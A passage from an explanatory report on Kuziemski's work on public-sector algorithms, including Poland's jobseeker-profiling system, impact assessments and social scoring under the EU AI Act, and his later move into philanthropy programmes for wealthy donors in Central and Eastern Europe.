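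A service like this makes suggestions to people, whereas the Polish software could exclude them from a programme. Kuziemski and Misuraca worried about the data such a service would need. To offer help at the right moment, the state has to know that someone has lost a job, had a child or fallen ill, and different agencies usually hold that information. They concluded that personalisation could turn public services into a way to centralise sensitive information.

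This was a warning about possible harm, with much less evidence of actual harm than in Poland. The risk depends on the system's design. A system that uses people's answers about their situation without storing them poses little danger, but one that builds a permanent profile from official records would give the state a new source of power over people. In 2022, Leikas and colleagues still described AuroraAI as a programme in development.

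### A common framework for assessing impact

Kuziemski and Misuraca wanted governments to use a common method to assess AI's potential impact. A company can tell from its sales whether an innovation works, but a job centre can't judge by demand because its clients usually have nowhere else to go. Evaluators therefore rely on what agencies report about themselves in interviews and surveys. Kuziemski and Misuraca suggested the Oslo Manual, the OECD's international guide to collecting data on innovation, as a starting point for better indicators. They also wanted governments to check whether their existing performance measures suited AI.

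The Polish case shows how hard it would be to design such a framework. The profiling system might have passed a test of efficiency, because it divided people as the ministry intended and made decisions more uniform across the country. Université Laval reports that Kuziemski and Misuraca wanted outside scrutiny when governments set a system's goals, buy it and put it to use. But the Polish ministry designed the questionnaire and formula itself, so checks on purchasing would have missed the most important choices. A single assessment in 2014 would have been out of date a year later, when the ministry changed the quotas.

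Scrutinising the goals would have been most useful. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the Polish system for Panoptykon, argues that governments should first ask whether to automate a decision at all, considering how much discretion it involves and how it could affect people's rights. Under Polish law, job centres had to provide "appropriate" help, and the law listed 15 factors but didn't specify how much each should count. Deciding what help to give therefore took a lot of judgement, so it was poorly suited to a fixed formula.

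Canada already had something like the proposed framework, an Algorithmic Impact Assessment that gives government systems a risk level. According to the World Privacy Forum, its designers have since revised the criteria, requirements and scoring. The Forum also interviewed an immigration lawyer who uses the assessment's public material. So a government can run such an assessment, but it has to keep updating it.

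Three cases are enough to support the paper's central claim, which is only that a minor system can become an instrument of control. Assessors can also draw questions from them, such as who loses access to a service and who gains access to data. To learn how often public-sector AI causes harm or which safeguards work best, researchers would need to compare many more systems, including some that worked well.

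### Algorithms in Polish administration since 2020

In October 2024, Namysłowska asked all 19 Polish ministries and three other offices whether they used AI or automated systems. Two ministries missed the 14-day legal deadline for replying, and seven asked for more time. Most of the others said they used neither. But Tereszkiewicz and colleagues point out that the answers seemed to leave out systems already in use, such as a government document manager with an AI tool for removing personal data. This supports Kuziemski and Misuraca's concern about self-reporting, since officials may not count, or even recognise, the systems they use.

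Secrecy has also continued since the profiling scheme ended. Polish banks send records of business transactions to a clearing house, whose software uses secret algorithms to estimate the risk of tax fraud. A high score can lead the authorities to freeze a company's account or refuse to register it for VAT. A Warsaw court heard a case about the system in 2018 but did not address the secrecy of the algorithm. The consequences for a company may be as serious as they were for a jobseeker, and the company has just as little chance of checking its score.

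ARBUZ, a tool at Poland's consumer protection office, fits the paper's account less well. It is AI in the usual sense, a neural network that searches consumer contracts for unfair terms. If it rates a clause as around 80% likely to be illegal, staff treat that as a strong signal and examine the clause themselves. They can then warn the company or open proceedings. ARBUZ also increases the state's power, but over companies and on behalf of their customers. Whether public-sector AI worsens an imbalance of power therefore depends partly on whom the government uses it against.

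GovTech Polska, a government innovation programme, has since supported experiments using algorithms to help decide who qualifies for social benefits. Poland's 2020 AI policy requires human oversight of such decisions and requires that citizens know whether a person or an algorithm made them. The profiling system would have formally met the oversight requirement, because a case-worker always had the final say.

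## What has he done since 2022?

Kuziemski moved from AI policy into philanthropy. By November 2022 he was managing director of Philanthropy for Impact, a programme that teaches wealthy people in Central and Eastern Europe how to give money in ways that strengthen democracy. He still held the post in October 2024, when Aspen Institute CE last edited its profile of him. That is his latest dated profile, so whether he still runs the programme in late 2026 is uncertain.

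He made the move some time after the Berkman Klein Center listed him as a returning affiliate for 2020-2021, and none of his biographical notes gives a reason for it. It was less abrupt than his AI columns might suggest, because he had helped set up an innovation network and a social enterprise before he held any research post. In 2022, Humanity in Action described his previous decade as "public policy, academia, and social entrepreneurship".

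### A course for wealthy donors

Kuziemski seems to have run and publicised Philanthropy for Impact, a programme that Igor and Andrzej Czernecki conceived, although Humanity in Action credits him with launching it. The programme is part of the EFC Foundation, a Polish charity that supports young people's education. The brothers' father, also called Andrzej, founded the charity. He made precision equipment for basic medical tests, supplied more than half of the world market, and turned his assets into an endowment in 2009. He died in 2012, and his sons set up the programme ten years later, according to the EFC Foundation's *Philanthropy for Impact*.

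The foundation first commissioned Agnieszka Sawczuk, an adviser on philanthropy, to study how Polish business leaders approached social causes. She interviewed more than 40 first- and second-generation entrepreneurs. Many Poles who made fortunes after communism ended in 1989 had passed their wealth to their children or were deciding how to give it away. Igor Czernecki concluded from the study that one-off donations were not enough. Because Sawczuk interviewed potential donors, her report is better evidence of what donors wanted than of what charities needed.

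A pilot of the programme took place in the summer of 2022. The foundation announced the programme at an awards ceremony of the Polish Business Roundtable, a business group that had helped with the research and with recruiting participants. Kuziemski announced the public launch on LinkedIn in early January 2023 and asked people to recommend candidates by the end of the month.

The organisers call the course a "Learning Journey". Humanity in Action reported that the 2023 edition would last two months and take about a dozen philanthropists to Prague and Warsaw. Harvard lecturers would teach leadership with the Flying Mind Foundation, whose team had co-founded a leadership academy in Poland. Ashoka, an international organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, would teach participants how to change the systems behind social problems. Intrinsic Labs would help them work out their own purpose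 in giving. Applicants had to be active philanthropists or considering philanthropy, but neither announcement mentions a minimum fortune or a pledge to give a particular amount.

### What the programme is meant to change

Systemic philanthropy is giving that aims to change the institutions behind a problem, not only to relieve its effects. Suppose a donor had wanted to help the unemployed people whom Poland's profiling system excluded from job-centre programmes. Paying for their training would have helped them without changing the system. The donor could instead have supported the Panoptykon Foundation, the watchdog that won access to the algorithm in court. That might have achieved nothing for years, but a successful challenge could have helped everyone the software classified.

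That uncertainty is a problem for the programme because Igor Czernecki also wanted "measurable results". Donors who fund training can count the people who finish the course and find work, but donors who fund a watchdog can seldom tell how much one grant contributed to a court ruling or a change in the law.

The programme's larger aim is democratic resilience, the capacity of a democracy's institutions and civil society to withstand pressure. Igor Czernecki described social organisations as part of a country's "democratic infrastructure". Private money can help them play that role, since a group that depends on state grants may lose them after criticising a minister. But relying on a few rich donors may make a group just as reluctant to criticise those donors.

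Large gifts also give wealthy people more influence over which public problems get attention, and voters cannot remove a donor. This is awkward for Kuziemski, who had criticised companies' influence over AI in three columns. His approach is easier to defend if donors support independent organisations and let them choose their targets. Neither announcement lists any organisation that participants funded, so it is hard to tell whether they did this.

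### The Zofia Institute and fellowships

Kuziemski also created the Zofia Institute, which the Obama Foundation's profile of him describes as "a small society of executives who participate in political philosophy seminars". It existed by November 2022, when Humanity in Action listed it among the organisations he had co-founded. Its members and the texts they discuss are not public. Like Philanthropy for Impact, the institute seems to rest on the idea that people with money or authority will use it better if they think more carefully about public life.

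He probably became a David Rockefeller Fellow of the Trilateral Commission in 2022. The Commission is a private forum for politicians, business leaders and academics from Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, and the fellowship is its program for younger people. He is not among the 15 European fellows in the Commission's *TC Membership List* from January 2022, but by that November his biography mentioned recognition from the Commission and from BMW Stiftung, a German foundation. He was still a fellow in October 2024.

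In 2023 he joined the European group of the Obama Foundation's leaders programme. The foundation chose 105 people that year from more than 4,000 applicants, 35 each for Africa, Asia-Pacific and Europe. Its profile of Kuziemski focuses on philanthropy and does not mention AI. It adds the G20 to the list of bodies he had advised, but gives no date or subject.

### The Batory Foundation's expert group

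His clearest remaining link with technology policy is the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Warsaw organisation that supports democracy and civil society. Aspen Institute CE and an undated Skoll Foundation profile both list him as a member of the Batory Foundation's Technology and Democracy Expert Group. The two notes are almost identical and probably come from the same text, so the second adds little confirmation.

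The Batory Foundation's English-language web page *Expert Groups* describes groups on law, elections, law-making, social services and local government, but it does not mention a technology group or Kuziemski. The technology group may be newer than the page, parts of which are out of date. The page gives the number of groups as three but describes five, and it lists the policy expert Krzysztof Izdebski under a different organisation, although he was working for Batory by November 2023.

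There is no known publication in the group's name, and nothing the Batory Foundation has published on technology can be firmly linked to Kuziemski. *Państwo podmiotowej cyfryzacji* (roughly, "a state of citizen-centred digitalisation"), the foundation's 2023 set of digital policy proposals, has seven signatories. Kuziemski is not one of them, and the paper does not mention the expert group. Izdebski signed for Batory, and three of the other signatories came from Panoptykon.

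He also did not write *Głosowanie internetowe. Dlaczego nie teraz?*, the foundation's 2024 paper on online voting. In it, Broniarz and Zieliński (2024) warn that computer systems are not secure enough. They point out that even people comfortable with smartphones and computers fall for online fraud, and that politicians' confidential emails have been leaking for years.

### Proposals close to his earlier work

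The 2023 paper better shows what kind of AI policy people around the foundation wanted. It was written for Poland's incoming government, and several of its proposals resemble Kuziemski's earlier ones, though there is no evidence that he influenced them.

In 2023, they wanted public bodies to assess how a planned system would affect human rights, with help from independent organisations and representatives of the people affected. They also wanted each public institution to tell citizens which AI and automated decision-making systems it used, for example by publishing a list. They cited France, where public agencies have to disclose such tools and explain how they work. Kuziemski and Misuraca had asked for impact assessments and outside scrutiny in 2020.

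A published list could have filled some of the gaps in the answers that Namysłowska got from Polish ministries a year later. But it would omit any system that officials didn't realize belonged on it. A ministry could have left the Polish profiling software off a list of AI because it was so simple, which is a good reason to include automated decisions of every kind, as the authors proposed.

The Batory Foundation paper also addresses the bargaining problem that Kuziemski's 2017 proposal on data ownership left open. It recommends data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and control its use together. It mentions trials in Switzerland and recommends that the Polish government fund pilots. For health records, the authors preferred a shared pool for research and innovation, overseen by a board representing the public, with patients able to opt out.

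They proposed a tax on the turnover of large digital companies, which they thought could raise about 1 billion zlotys a year. The money would fund public and cooperative computing infrastructure, AI research, a second Polish supercomputer, and civic groups working on the safety and transparency of AI systems.

The authors complained that business representatives dominated the government's advisory bodies, and suggested competitive grants so that civic groups and independent experts could take part from the start. Grants would partly meet Himmelreich's objection about resources, because the poorest groups would no longer have to bear the cost alone. The total cost would be no lower, though, and officials would gain some influence over which critics could afford to take part. Private donors could fund the same groups without giving officials that influence. Such funding would be an obvious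 way to combine Kuziemski's philanthropy with his interest in technology, but there is no evidence that participants in his programme have paid for such work.

He has also returned to the Coalition for Polish Innovations, which he chaired in 2016. In October 2024, Aspen Institute CE listed him as a board member of both the coalition and the Harvard Club of Poland. He was probably still on the coalition's board when it launched its programme for business leaders and scientists that December.

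### A project on social scoring

Since 2020, the closest Kuziemski has come to a public statement on AI is a project about social scoring. He was one of thirty Landecker Democracy Fellows in 2022-2023, in a programme run by Humanity in Action and the Alfred Landecker Foundation. Each fellow's work was meant to strengthen democracy and local communities. Kuziemski planned a short podcast series and a public dialogue about how organisations in Europe score people. Neither appears in his profiles from 2023 and 2024.

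Humanity in Action's *Beyond Black Mirror* is named after a British television series, one episode of which imagines a society where people's ratings of each other decide how they can live. The article defines social scoring as combining data from different sources to make "a value judgment about an individual". It traces the practice back to the industrialisation of Europe and the United States, when scores that mixed a person's past transactions with opinions about their character helped businesses decide whom to trust. The amount of information available has since grown, as companies watch people on a large scale and public bodies try to share their records.

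Poland's profiling of unemployed people fits this definition well, so Kuziemski's interest in scoring was a continuation of his study with Misuraca.

The EU's AI Act has since banned some social scoring by companies and governments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers AI systems that judge people by their social behaviour or personal traits and lead to unfair treatment. Treatment is especially likely to count as unfair if the data come from unrelated parts of a person's life or the consequences are out of proportion to the behaviour.

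Much of the scoring that Europeans encounter remains legal. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, traces the ban to fears about China's Social Credit System, a government plan announced in 2014 to rate every citizen's conduct. European organisations score people for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether to lend them money, measuring their productivity at work or looking for benefit fraud. Genicot finds that the Act does not aim to prohibit these uses.

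The ban might not have stopped the Polish scheme either. Job centres mostly used information about work to decide who should get help finding work, so it would be hard to argue that the data came from an unrelated part of life. Excluding someone from all the regular programmes because of a few interview answers looks more clearly disproportionate. But the ban applies only to AI, and a rule-based program may fall outside it even if the result is unfair.
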